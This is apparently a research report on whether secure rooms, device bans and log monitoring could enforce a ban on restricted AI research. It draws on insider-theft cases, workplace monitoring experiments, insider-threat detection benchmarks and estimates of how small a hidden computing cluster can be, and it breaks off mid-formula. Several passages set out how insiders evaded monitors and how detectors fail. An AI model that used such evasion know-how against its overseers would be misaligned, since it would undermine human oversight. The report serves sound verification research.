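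In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as reasoning that the trial produced no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that he meant to give it any secrets. The evidence showed only that he eventually hoped to make money from the government.

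Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

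Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that description is fair, Google, one of the world's best-equipped technology companies, took 19 months to discover a careless theft by an amateur. Someone trained by an intelligence service would probably be harder to catch.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

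OpenAI's staff found a hidden recorder much faster, after about two days. On about 30 September 2026, they discovered it in a USB port on the back of a television in a San Francisco executive conference room, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden it in toilet paper. OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. Executives often discussed unreleased research, product plans and dealings with the government in that room.

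On 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet been tried.

The conference room was off limits to Alfozan, but it had no camera when the recorder went in. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, describes how investigators pieced the case together from other records:

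- Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September.
- He had used a workplace software tool to ask repeatedly about the company's buildings, meeting rooms, room sizes and calendars.
- After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room. The FBI says it filmed him coming in and checking behind the television.
- He left a bag unattended in another room, with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder inside.

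OpenAI said it had also used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it had come from.

The first two records would have looked ordinary before anyone found the recorder. Engineers walk past conference rooms all day, and someone who has worked at a company for a year may still need to look up where a meeting is. The records became useful because investigators knew from the discovery which room and which days to examine. An inspector looking for restricted research would have the same difficulty with badge logs and search histories, which are hard to interpret until there is a specific suspicion.

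OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Software on his work computer would have been unlikely to detect the recording, because the sound never had to pass through that computer. A ban on personal electronics would have helped more, because bringing in the recorder would have been a violation, and a guard who found it could have acted without proving what it was for. But a recorder the size of a thumb is easy to conceal, and equipment that detects phone signals could miss one that only stores sound.

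The camera inside the room produced the most direct evidence, but US government rules restrict this kind of monitoring in secure rooms. A body enforcing a research ban would have to decide whether the extra evidence is worth the risk that a camera will also record secrets.

Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, disputes any link to espionage. In a motion for Alfozan's release, Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a blog summary of CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed the investigation was over. The complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with a recording. The single charge carries at most five years in prison and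 a $250,000 fine.

The two sides also disagree about his family's travel. Prosecutors said Alfozan had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia on 12 October for himself, his wife and their baby, and that the Saudi government had originally paid for the wife's and child's tickets. After that flight fell through, a member of the Saudi military booked new tickets for the two of them. The defence said the man was a relative by marriage and the wife had left because of her visa, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

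On 24 November a magistrate judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, and three long-standing friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day prosecutors asked a court to send him back to jail, arguing that his contacts with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a federal judge would hear the request on 3 December.

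### Photographing files at home: the TSMC leak

Of these cases, the 2025 leak at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is the best example of monitoring that produced the first lead. The company noticed unusual access to its technical files and reported it. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people. They accused a former TSMC engineer, who had moved to the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, of asking former colleagues for details of TSMC's newest manufacturing process. Prosecutors said the aim was to help Tokyo Electron sell more machines for that process.

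Prosecutors accused TSMC staff of opening the files while working remotely, where they could photograph the screen with a phone. The company's software records the same activity whether someone photographs a page or only reads it, but TSMC could still notice unusual patterns of file access. A more patient employee who photographed only the documents they opened for their normal work would have been harder to detect.

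A phone ban at the office would not have prevented this, because staff could read the files from elsewhere. A device ban is effective only if the company also blocks remote access to sensitive systems. AI researchers who are used to checking experiments from home would notice losing that access at least as much as losing their phones.

Prosecutors said the requests for information ran from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, so the alleged copying could have continued for more than a year before the monitoring detected it.

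### Leaks from US classified facilities

Classified facilities ban phones and admit only people with clearances, but insiders have carried secrets out on paper and in their heads.

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. From about January 2022 until April 2023 he shared classified information on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of unlawfully keeping and sharing defence secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

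Teixeira had a top-secret clearance and worked in a secure building. At first he copied out the text of documents. According to the FBI's affidavit, he then worried about being caught transcribing at work, so he took documents home and photographed them. The building's phone ban did not prevent the photographs because he took them at home.

The Air Force inspector general's 2023 report found that his unit did not monitor what people printed. Small crews worked at night, and one person might spend hours alone in part of the building. Anyone on that shift could have printed many intelligence documents without supervision. The unit also invited its technical staff to intelligence briefings to help them understand the purpose of their work, which blurred the rule that people should see only what their job requires.

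A colleague saw Teixeira taking notes on classified material in September 2022, and the following month supervisors told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his duties. A colleague saw him doing so again in January 2023. Some members of the unit knew of up to four incidents, but those who knew the most chose not to report the full details, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

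The documents spread from Teixeira's small group to larger forums, and newspapers reported the leak on 6 April 2023. The FBI arrested him a week later. Investigators identified him with help from Discord's account records, and the government's logs showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents shortly before it appeared online. As in Ding's case, the logs confirmed what had happened after someone outside the monitoring system revealed it.

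Nathan Laatsch, a Defense Intelligence Agency specialist arrested by the FBI in May 2025, worked in the division that looks for leakers such as Jack Teixeira. Prosecutors say he offered secrets to a friendly foreign government, and that the FBI heard about the offer in March. An undercover agent then posed as an official of that government. According to prosecutors, Laatsch copied classified information by hand onto a notepad at his desk over about three days and took the pages out of the building. He allegedly left a storage drive with typed versions in a park on 1 May, and later folded more notes and hid them in his clothes.

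If the allegations are true, he avoided most computer monitoring by taking handwritten notes, though a guard searching him at the exit might have found them. Because the FBI was watching him for most of the period the charges cover, the case does not show how long he would have gone undetected otherwise.

Ana Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency as an analyst in 1985 and spied for Cuba until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. According to the FBI's history of the case, she never took documents out of the office. She memorised what she read, typed it up on a laptop at home and saved it on encrypted disks. She pleaded guilty in 2002 and was sentenced to 25 years.

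Montes memorized the information she leaked, so no search or phone detector could have found it. A log of her reading would have looked normal because reading such material was part of her job as an analyst. In 1996, a colleague reported a vague suspicion about her. A security officer interviewed her, learned nothing and filed the report away. He remembered her four years later, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington.

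### How the six cases compare

| Case and legal position | Controls in place | What failed or was missing | What exposed the person | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google: convicted of theft, appealing | Badges, entrance cameras, transfer logs, data loss prevention | Nobody searched his older transfers after the first alert | News of a talk in Beijing | 19 months |
| Alfozan, OpenAI: charged, pleaded not guilty | Restricted room, cameras elsewhere in the office | No camera in the room | Staff found the recorder | About 2 days |
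| TSMC staff: charged in August 2025 | Monitoring of access to files | Remote access with phones nearby | Unusual access to files | Possibly more than a year |
| Teixeira, Air National Guard: pleaded guilty | Clearance, secure building, access logs | No monitoring of printing; colleagues withheld details | Documents spread online | About 15 months |
| Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency: charged in May 2025 | Clearance, secure building, computer monitoring | Handwritten notes left the building | A tip about his offer | Unknown; arrest within three months of the tip |
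| Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency: pleaded guilty | Clearance, secure building | No control can stop someone from remembering | A search for a Cuban agent and a colleague's old report | 16 years |

TSMC is the only case in which monitoring clearly provided the first lead. Monitoring also gave Google a lead, but the company accepted Ding's explanation. Reports from people who noticed something odd, including OpenAI's staff and Montes's colleague, were at least as useful. An agreement that funded monitoring software but neglected protected ways to report a colleague would leave out much of what worked in these cases.

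The short time to discovery at OpenAI does not prove better security. Anyone might find a recorder behind a television, whereas Ding's uploads were a few entries among a very large number of legitimate transfers.

### The people who never appear in court records

These cases are public because somebody noticed the insider. Insiders nobody noticed are missing, and this selection bias means the table can't show what share of insiders the controls catch.

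The same bias affects the times in the last column. Suppose 100 employees leak secrets, and investigators catch 50 of them within a year and never catch the others. Someone looking only at the known cases would conclude that discovery takes less than a year, although half the leakers were still free to continue. Montes looks like an extreme case partly because most spies who last that long may never be caught.

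Cases in which the controls worked are also missing. An employee who never photographs a screen because their phone is in a locker does not end up in court, nor does someone who sees a camera and decides not to hide a recorder. Employers also deal with many offenders privately, as universities did with most of the scientists who hid foreign ties from the US National Institutes of Health. AI companies may have caught other people through monitoring and dismissed them without telling anyone.

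Prosecutors also prefer cases they can prove, and camera footage and files in a personal account make good evidence. A researcher who describes a training method to a friend over dinner leaves almost no evidence. Court records therefore probably make logs and cameras look more useful, and leaks from memory rarer, than they are.

Even without these biases, six cases could not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar workplaces had no leak or had one that went unnoticed. Testers can avoid part of the problem by committing harmless violations on purpose and counting how many the controls catch.

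### Stolen secrets and forbidden research

Apart from Ding's hidden posts, these cases concern information leaving a workplace. A research ban is meant to stop people from doing certain work, whether or not any information leaves.

In all six cases the employer was the victim and wanted to find the culprit. Google searched its own logs, and OpenAI installed a camera and called the FBI. Managers who had ordered forbidden research themselves would have good reason not to check the logs.

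Ding worked for an outside project without Google's knowledge. The uploads proved the theft, but he might have been useful to a start-up without them. In November 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, he circulated a Zhisuan document that promoted the team's experience with Google's very large computing platform. He had gained that experience during four years in his job and would have taken it to Beijing even if Google had blocked every file. Without the uploads, the remaining signs of his outside work would have been his long stays in China, the borrowed badge and the talk.

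Late discovery would also be harder to remedy under a research ban than at a company. A company that discovers a theft late can still sue, prosecute or change its plans, but inspectors cannot take back the knowledge that restricted research produces once other people have it. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's uploads. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall almost sixfold in that time. A ban would presumably slow that progress, but a covert team that went unnoticed for as long could still seriously undermine the ban.

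Forbidden research can be easier to detect than a leak. Montes only had to read and remember, and Alfozan allegedly needed a few minutes alone in a room. Developing a new training method usually takes many experiments, and each one run on a company's chips can leave a record of the code, the person and the time. An inspector who understood those records would have far more chances to notice the work than OpenAI had to notice a recorder behind a television.

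## Experiments and test data: whether monitoring deters or detects

Court cases cannot show how often monitoring works, because they leave out both the people it deterred and the people it missed. Experiments can fill part of that gap. Some researchers have measured whether people behave differently when they know their employer is watching, and others have tested whether software can identify a guilty employee from millions of log entries. Monitoring can succeed at one and fail at the other, since a camera that nobody checks may still deter thieves, and hidden software may catch people without deterring anyone.

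### Theft alerts in 392 restaurants

The best evidence that monitoring deters misconduct comes from a study of restaurant waiters. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants in five chains that installed Restaurant Guard, a program that searches sales records for signs of six kinds of theft. In the most common kind, a waiter takes a drink that one customer has paid for and moves it to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. The restaurant records one sale instead of two, and the waiter keeps the difference. Managers received a weekly report that named the waiters involved.

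The installers' travel schedule determined when each restaurant got the program, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with similar ones still waiting. The vendor also ran the program on older sales records, which let the researchers count suspected thefts that occurred before managers could see any reports.

After monitoring was installed, identified theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22 percent. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, so it was more than a brief reaction to the change. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 percent.

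Most of the change came from the same waiters behaving differently and not from turnover, and Pierce and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the version published in 2015. Managers rarely fired anyone, partly because they would have had to replace much of their staff. Many just told the waiters about the new program. Waiters with suspected past thefts were more likely to leave, apparently by choice.

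In this study, the same program deterred thefts and counted them, so a waiter who switched to a method it could not detect would have looked honest. This weakness would also matter under a research ban. The rise in restaurant revenue makes it unlikely that most thieves switched. The program also reported only blatant cases, because its designers wanted to avoid accusing innocent people. The thefts it identified averaged just $108 a week per restaurant.

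Waiters who stopped stealing could make up some of the lost income by selling more and earning larger tips. An AI researcher could similarly switch from restricted to permitted work. That would appeal to someone who wants a successful career, but much less to someone who believes the ban is wrong or is being paid by a foreign government to break it.

### Curtains on a factory floor

Being watched can also make people hide useful work. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese factory, then the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones, where managers could see across the whole floor. Bernstein placed students on the production lines as ordinary workers. They found that staff had developed better ways of doing their jobs but hid them when managers were looking, because the methods broke official procedure.

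Bernstein then chose two production lines at random and put curtains around them for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so the experiment compared four shifts behind curtains with 28 in the open. Defect-free output rose from 216 to 240 units an hour behind the curtains, while in the open it went from 219 to 218. Bernstein's statistical estimates of the gain range from about 15 to 25 units an hour, or roughly 7 to 12 percent.

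The gain probably did not come from people working harder because they knew researchers were studying them. The night shift thought the curtains were there for the day shift, and its output rose even more. A bigger concern is that only two physical lines had curtains, so something unusual about one line could have affected the result.

Workers said the curtains let them fix small problems without waiting for an engineer, try out ideas before explaining them to management, and avoid interruptions. They could still see one another, and many learned their neighbours' jobs.

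The experiment measured output, so it cannot show whether monitoring prevents serious misconduct. But it suggests a problem for inspectors. If researchers hide harmless experiments to avoid awkward questions, inspectors will find it harder to tell who is hiding misconduct. AI research depends on trying things nobody planned, probably much more than phone assembly does.

### When monitored people cheat more

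In one experiment, monitoring made people more likely to break the rules. Before running it, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees (*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, 2022). Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. Employers may install monitoring because their staff already misbehave, so the survey could not show whether monitoring caused the misbehaviour.

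The researchers therefore gave 200 other employees a series of tasks, told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who thought they were being monitored cheated more and were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The effect was weaker when the organisers treated participants respectfully and paid them the promised reward. The article gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The group published the full study as *Stripped of agency* (2023).

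News coverage made the finding sound broader. Mellor's (2022) Fortune article, *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off*, had a headline suggesting that monitoring could make people steal more. Only the survey included questions about stealing, so the evidence for that claim is correlational.

Pooling many studies gives a less dramatic result. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 70 samples and reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

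| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.09 is very small, and means that monitoring accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences in rule-breaking between people. The data on rule-breaking came from employees' reports about themselves or their colleagues and included minor matters such as browsing the web at work. The pool also includes Thiel and colleagues' work, so the pooled result does not independently confirm it.

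The correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking also varies widely between workplaces. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate, monitoring is associated with less rule-breaking in a little over a quarter of workplaces.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that staff attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively. The final version, published in 2023, found no consistent improvement in performance.

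### Why the results differ

The restaurants monitored a few specific acts that everyone recognised as theft, and the reports named the person responsible. Participants in the study by Thiel and colleagues knew only that someone was watching them. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter restaurant theft, and suggest that it works best when a specific offence brings a quick response.

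A research ban would include both clear and vague rules. "No phones in this room" is as clear as "do not steal", and a guard who finds a phone can act at once. "Do not do restricted research" is much vaguer, and an expert might need weeks to decide whether someone has broken the rule. Monitoring may therefore be better at keeping phones out of the room than at preventing restricted research inside it.

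Skilled work is also harder to monitor without side effects. The factory workers' departures from procedure often helped the factory, whereas stealing from a bill never helps a restaurant. Few of the pooled studies examined work like that done in a research laboratory. Siegel and colleagues note that field studies have concentrated on call centres, and they describe one laboratory experiment in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

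*The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) reports a randomised trial with online workers. Surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average, but output fell when managers did not explain why they had introduced or removed it. Giving a reason takes almost no effort, so any monitoring scheme should include one.

Who sees the data may also matter. FAU's *Article published* (2025) describes a study in which 886 people responded to imagined workplaces. When managers had access to the monitoring results, participants felt it invaded their privacy more and were less willing to accept it. This might favour sending researchers' logs to an inspector instead of their manager. But participants were not asked about an inspector from a rival country, whom AI researchers might trust even less than their manager.

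Results from real workplaces are less encouraging. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) reports on a survey of blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations. More monitoring was associated with more stress, and neither its perceived purpose nor employees' influence over decisions clearly changed that. Fair treatment may still reduce cheating, which the survey did not measure, but it may not make monitoring less stressful.

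All these studies concern ordinary people who might steal a little, cheat on a task or bend a procedure. None includes anyone who planned a serious violation for months or had a government's help, so they are more relevant to a researcher tempted to try a forbidden idea one afternoon than to a committed member of a covert project.

### How researchers build a simulated office

Even if monitoring deters few people, it might still catch those who break the rules. To measure that, researchers need logs in which they know who is guilty. Companies seldom share such logs, so most tests use artificial ones from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

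CERT simulates an organisation whose employees log in and out, send emails, open files, visit websites and plug in devices. Each employee has a job and a simulated personality. A program generates the employees' innocent activity by drawing at random from assumed patterns of behaviour. CERT then adds scripted incidents in which a few employees misuse their access.

*DMFI* (2025), which presents a language-model detector, describes the widely used release 4.2 as containing more than 32 million records from 1,000 users between January 2010 and May 2011. About one record in 4,400 (7,323 in total) is labelled as an anomaly. Seventy of the users, or 7 percent, are insiders, almost certainly a far higher share than in a normal company. The later release 6.2 has only five insiders, so catching one more or one fewer changes the hit rate by 20 percentage points.

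The hit rate is the share of guilty cases that the software flags. A case may be a person, a day's work or a single event, so the false alarm rate may be the share of innocent days or events flagged rather than the share of innocent people. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are guilty. Many papers also report an F1 score, which combines precision and the hit rate into one number between 0 and 1.

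A program's hit rate can change greatly depending on whether researchers count each person or each day as a case. The insiders in release 4.2 have 1,362 incident days between them, or about 19 each. A program that flags each insider on one of those days would have a hit rate of 100 percent by person but about 5 percent by day.

### The best scores from 2025 and 2026

*Insight-LLM* (2025) reports some of the highest scores. It combines a language model with several other ways of representing the logs. In two CERT releases, it caught almost all the guilty cases and flagged about one in 20 innocent ones.

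*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) has lower scores, but its test is more useful because it counts people, as an investigator would. Its software raises an alert only when several kinds of evidence point to the same person. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) instead gave two general-purpose language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a set of 381 logs of innocent activity and four from insiders.

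| Test | Data | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Insight-LLM* | CERT release 4.2 | 96.8% | 4.8% | 96.3% |
| *Insight-LLM* | CERT release 5.2 | 94.7% | 5.0% | 95.1% |
| *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* | CERT release 4.2, counted by person | 81.4% | about 4.5% | 57.6% |
| *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach*, Sonnet 3.7 | 385 artificial logs | 100% | 10.1% | 9.4% |

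The false alarm rates in the table differ by a factor of about two, but precision ranges from 9 to 96 percent, mostly because the tests contained different proportions of guilty cases. The *Insight-LLM* figures are consistent with each other only if about half of its test cases were guilty. If 7 percent had been guilty, as among the users of release 4.2, the same hit and false alarm rates would have given a precision of about 60 percent. In the Sonnet test, only about 1 percent of the logs were guilty cases, so there were roughly 38 false alarms and four correct ones.

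The 4.5 percent in the table is derived from the other results in that row, which match a system that caught 57 of the 70 insiders and flagged 42 of the 930 innocent users. Requiring several kinds of evidence cut false alarms from about 80 a day under simpler rules to about six. A stricter version produced less than one false alarm every two days but caught almost nobody. CERT is not real company data, although the paper describes it that way, so these results do not show that the method would work in a real office.

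Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms, but a good overall score does not guarantee this. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on 2,904 artificial records, of which 96.4 percent were noise. Models with the same F1 score flagged innocent activity at such different rates that some would be unusable in practice.

### Flagging the person instead of the conduct

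Software can also give someone a high score for being unusual, whatever they did that day. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on the records of innocent CERT users. The model then predicted the text of each user's daily records, and days it predicted badly got high scores.

Angdembay measured how often a detector scored an incident day higher than a normal day, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. The detector did so 66 percent of the time when the score counted the whole record, and 84 percent when it counted only what the user did. The excluded lines, which described the date and the user's job and personality, had been obscuring the difference between incident days and normal days.

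Leaving users' profiles out of the score did not remove their influence completely, because the model still took them as input. When Angdembay paired a day's activity with another user's profile, the model predicted the same behaviour less well. A researcher with an unusual job could therefore look more suspicious than a colleague who did the same things.

Angdembay tested explanations of the software's alerts based on patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on incident days. Removing those patterns made the model worse at predicting what users did, but no more so on incident days than on similar normal days, so the patterns were not specific to misconduct.

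Angdembay also compared each removal with a control, a similar change to the model that left the patterns in place. The result depended heavily on how the test defined "similar". In 33 of 34 runs, moving at most 18 percent of the way between two standard definitions was predicted to erase the difference between the removal and the control. In practice, a shift of that size removed at least 58 percent of the difference or reversed it. An inspector should therefore check the logged activity behind an alert before relying on the software's explanation for it.

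### Why simulated offices flatter the software

Real employees are less predictable than the simulated ones in CERT's test data. They change projects, cover for sick colleagues, and open a stranger's document because someone mentioned it. Software trained on simulated behavior may never encounter such events in testing, so its false alarm rate will look too low.

*Chimera* (2025) used AI agents to simulate work and insider attacks at a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution. Existing detectors had an average F1 score of 0.83 on the resulting logs, compared with 0.99 on the CERT logs. Both sets of logs are artificial, so scores in a real office could be lower still.

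CERT's insiders also follow a fixed script, while a real insider can learn what triggers an alert and avoid it. Researchers have tested on the same releases for years, which makes it easy to design a program that detects those 70 insiders and few others. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) reports that detection systems in use still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review, and suggests that AI agents could take over some of the work.

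*RedChronos* (2025) used internal security logs from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, as well as simulated data. Part of the test on those logs measured how much daily review work a language model could save. A company can save a lot of work without catching more insiders, so the two need separate measurements.

### Staged insiders at Google

Google has tested detection under more realistic conditions. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe a system that the company has used since 2018 to look for insider threats. They staged a range of attacks and mixed the records with those of real activity by Google's staff, who perform tens of billions of actions a year.

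Facade checks whether it makes sense for a particular employee to access a particular document or database. It builds one numerical summary of the employee from their role, team, projects and meetings, and another of the document or database from the people who have used it before. Training brings the two summaries close together when the access is normal. If an engineer who works on maps opens a chip design that only the hardware team uses, the summaries are far apart and the event gets a high score. The system learns from innocent activity and artificial mismatches, so it needs no examples of real crimes.

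Facade detected the simulated attackers with a false alarm rate below 0.01 percent per user per day. At a company with 100,000 employees, that means wrongly flagging no more than ten people a day, which matches the team's goal of ten investigations daily. A rate of about 1 percent, common in academic tests, would mean wrongly flagging about 1,000 people a day. For single events, such as opening one sensitive document, Facade's false alarm rate was as low as 0.0003 percent.

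Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict setting makes the system miss more insiders. Google was also testing its own product. Still, within weeks of its introduction, Facade uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected, which no test on simulated data can do.

Facade is designed to detect access outside a person's normal work, so it is better suited to protecting secrets than to enforcing a research ban. It was already running when Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in 2022, but it would have been unlikely to flag his access to files he used in his job. It would also be unlikely to flag a researcher who broke a ban using their own project's code.

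Facade also ignores unusual events when several people with similar colleagues do similar things at about the same time, since they probably share a business reason. This is sensible for catching a lone thief, but Facade, like other behaviour analytics, would probably miss a whole team doing restricted research on its manager's orders.

### An experiment that could be run

None of these studies tested research staff, secure rooms or forbidden research, although a search aimed at those subjects might find a study that did. An experiment could begin to fill this gap by using a harmless rule instead of a real ban.

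The organisers could hire 400 machine-learning engineers for two weeks to improve a small AI model, with a bonus for good results. They would forbid one technique that makes the task easier, is simple enough to try on a private laptop and leaves a trace in the finished model. Half the engineers, chosen at random, would work on monitored computers in an ordinary office. The others would use the same computers in a room where personal devices are banned. The organisers could count violations by examining every finished model, without relying on the monitoring being tested. With 200 people in each group, they would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in rule-breaking from 20 to 10 percent.

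A second round could test detection. The organisers would secretly ask 40 of the engineers to break the rule and pay them extra if nobody caught them. Analysts would then search the logs without knowing how many violators there were. If they caught 30, the hit rate would be 75 percent, with a margin of error from about 60 to 86 percent.

The false alarm rate would be harder to measure. Even if the analysts accused none of the 360 other engineers, and all of them were innocent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8 percent. Measuring a rate as low as Google's would require records of far more days of innocent work, which only the companies' own logs could supply. An AI company could run a similar test by having a few volunteers carry out a harmless project that resembles restricted research, without telling its security team.

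Participants working two weeks for a bonus would not have the strong beliefs, foreign government support or fear of prison that can shape real violations, so the results would mainly apply to opportunists. The organisers could still test violations directed by an employer by having some team leaders quietly tell everyone to use the forbidden technique and hide it from the inspectors. Comparing those teams with the lone violators would show how much detection depends on the employer wanting to find violations.

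## Reasoned estimates: how much secret AI research these controls could reach

Nobody has measured how much secret AI research a secure workplace would prevent, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. It depends mainly on how many hours researchers spend outside the room, how much computing power a forbidden experiment needs, and how many people inspectors have to watch. Published estimates exist for the last two. The hours and the main detection rates below are assumptions, and changing them can change the result a good deal.

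### Hours outside the room

A researcher who spends 50 of the week's 168 hours in a secure facility and sleeps for 56 has 62 waking hours left, which is more than the time observed at the facility. Travel, meals and family take up much of that time. If the researcher could spare 15 hours a week for a covert project, the project would gain about 30 percent of a full-time worker, and ten such people would do the work of three. An expert might also be very useful in just an hour a week by telling a full-time team which of its five ideas is worth trying.

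A researcher's private computer can also run experiments all week, including the 50 hours its owner spends in the secure room. The device ban would stop the owner from checking on it during the day, so if a program crashed at ten in the morning, the computing time until evening would be wasted. This would be a nuisance but would not stop a determined person.

### What eight chips can do

Much past AI research needed little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Barnett used the original papers to estimate how much computing each innovation took. About half would have been possible on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips.

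The transformer is the most striking example. The experiments in the paper that introduced it ran on one machine with eight older chips and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed could repeat them in about 28 hours.

Eight H100s would have cost about $250,000 in 2025. They fall below the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so someone could lawfully keep a machine with eight of them at home, and only the research done on it would be illegal.

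Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and early trials that were never published, which may have used much more computing than the successes. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully than well-funded companies do. The hardware used for each innovation has roughly doubled every year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. Eight chips would then be enough for a much smaller share of new ideas, unless the growth mostly reflects companies using more chips simply because they have them.

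Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones. A covert group could collect promising ideas using small machines at home, but it would need a bigger cluster to learn which of them improve a leading model.

Inspectors might not find that cluster either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how visible hidden computing would be at different sizes.

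| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power use | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 1,000, which is enough to test serious ideas, would therefore be small enough to be mistaken for a supermarket.

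### How many people to watch

The number of relevant researchers depends on how broadly a government defines them. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six recent models and estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A few hundred of these probably matter most. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. A broader definition could include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, or even the millions who have some technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

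At the building costs worked out earlier, secure rooms for 5,000 people would cost roughly $260 million to $750 million, and rooms for 20,000 about $1 billion to $3 billion. The United States and China could afford either, but many of the additional 15,000 people would work at universities and small firms that have never run a secure building.

### Why most flagged people would be innocent

Suppose inspectors monitor 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom are secretly breaking the ban, and that the monitoring flags 80 percent of violators and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 16 violators, miss four, and wrongly flag about 200 other people. Only about 7 percent of those flagged would be violators.

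The general formula is

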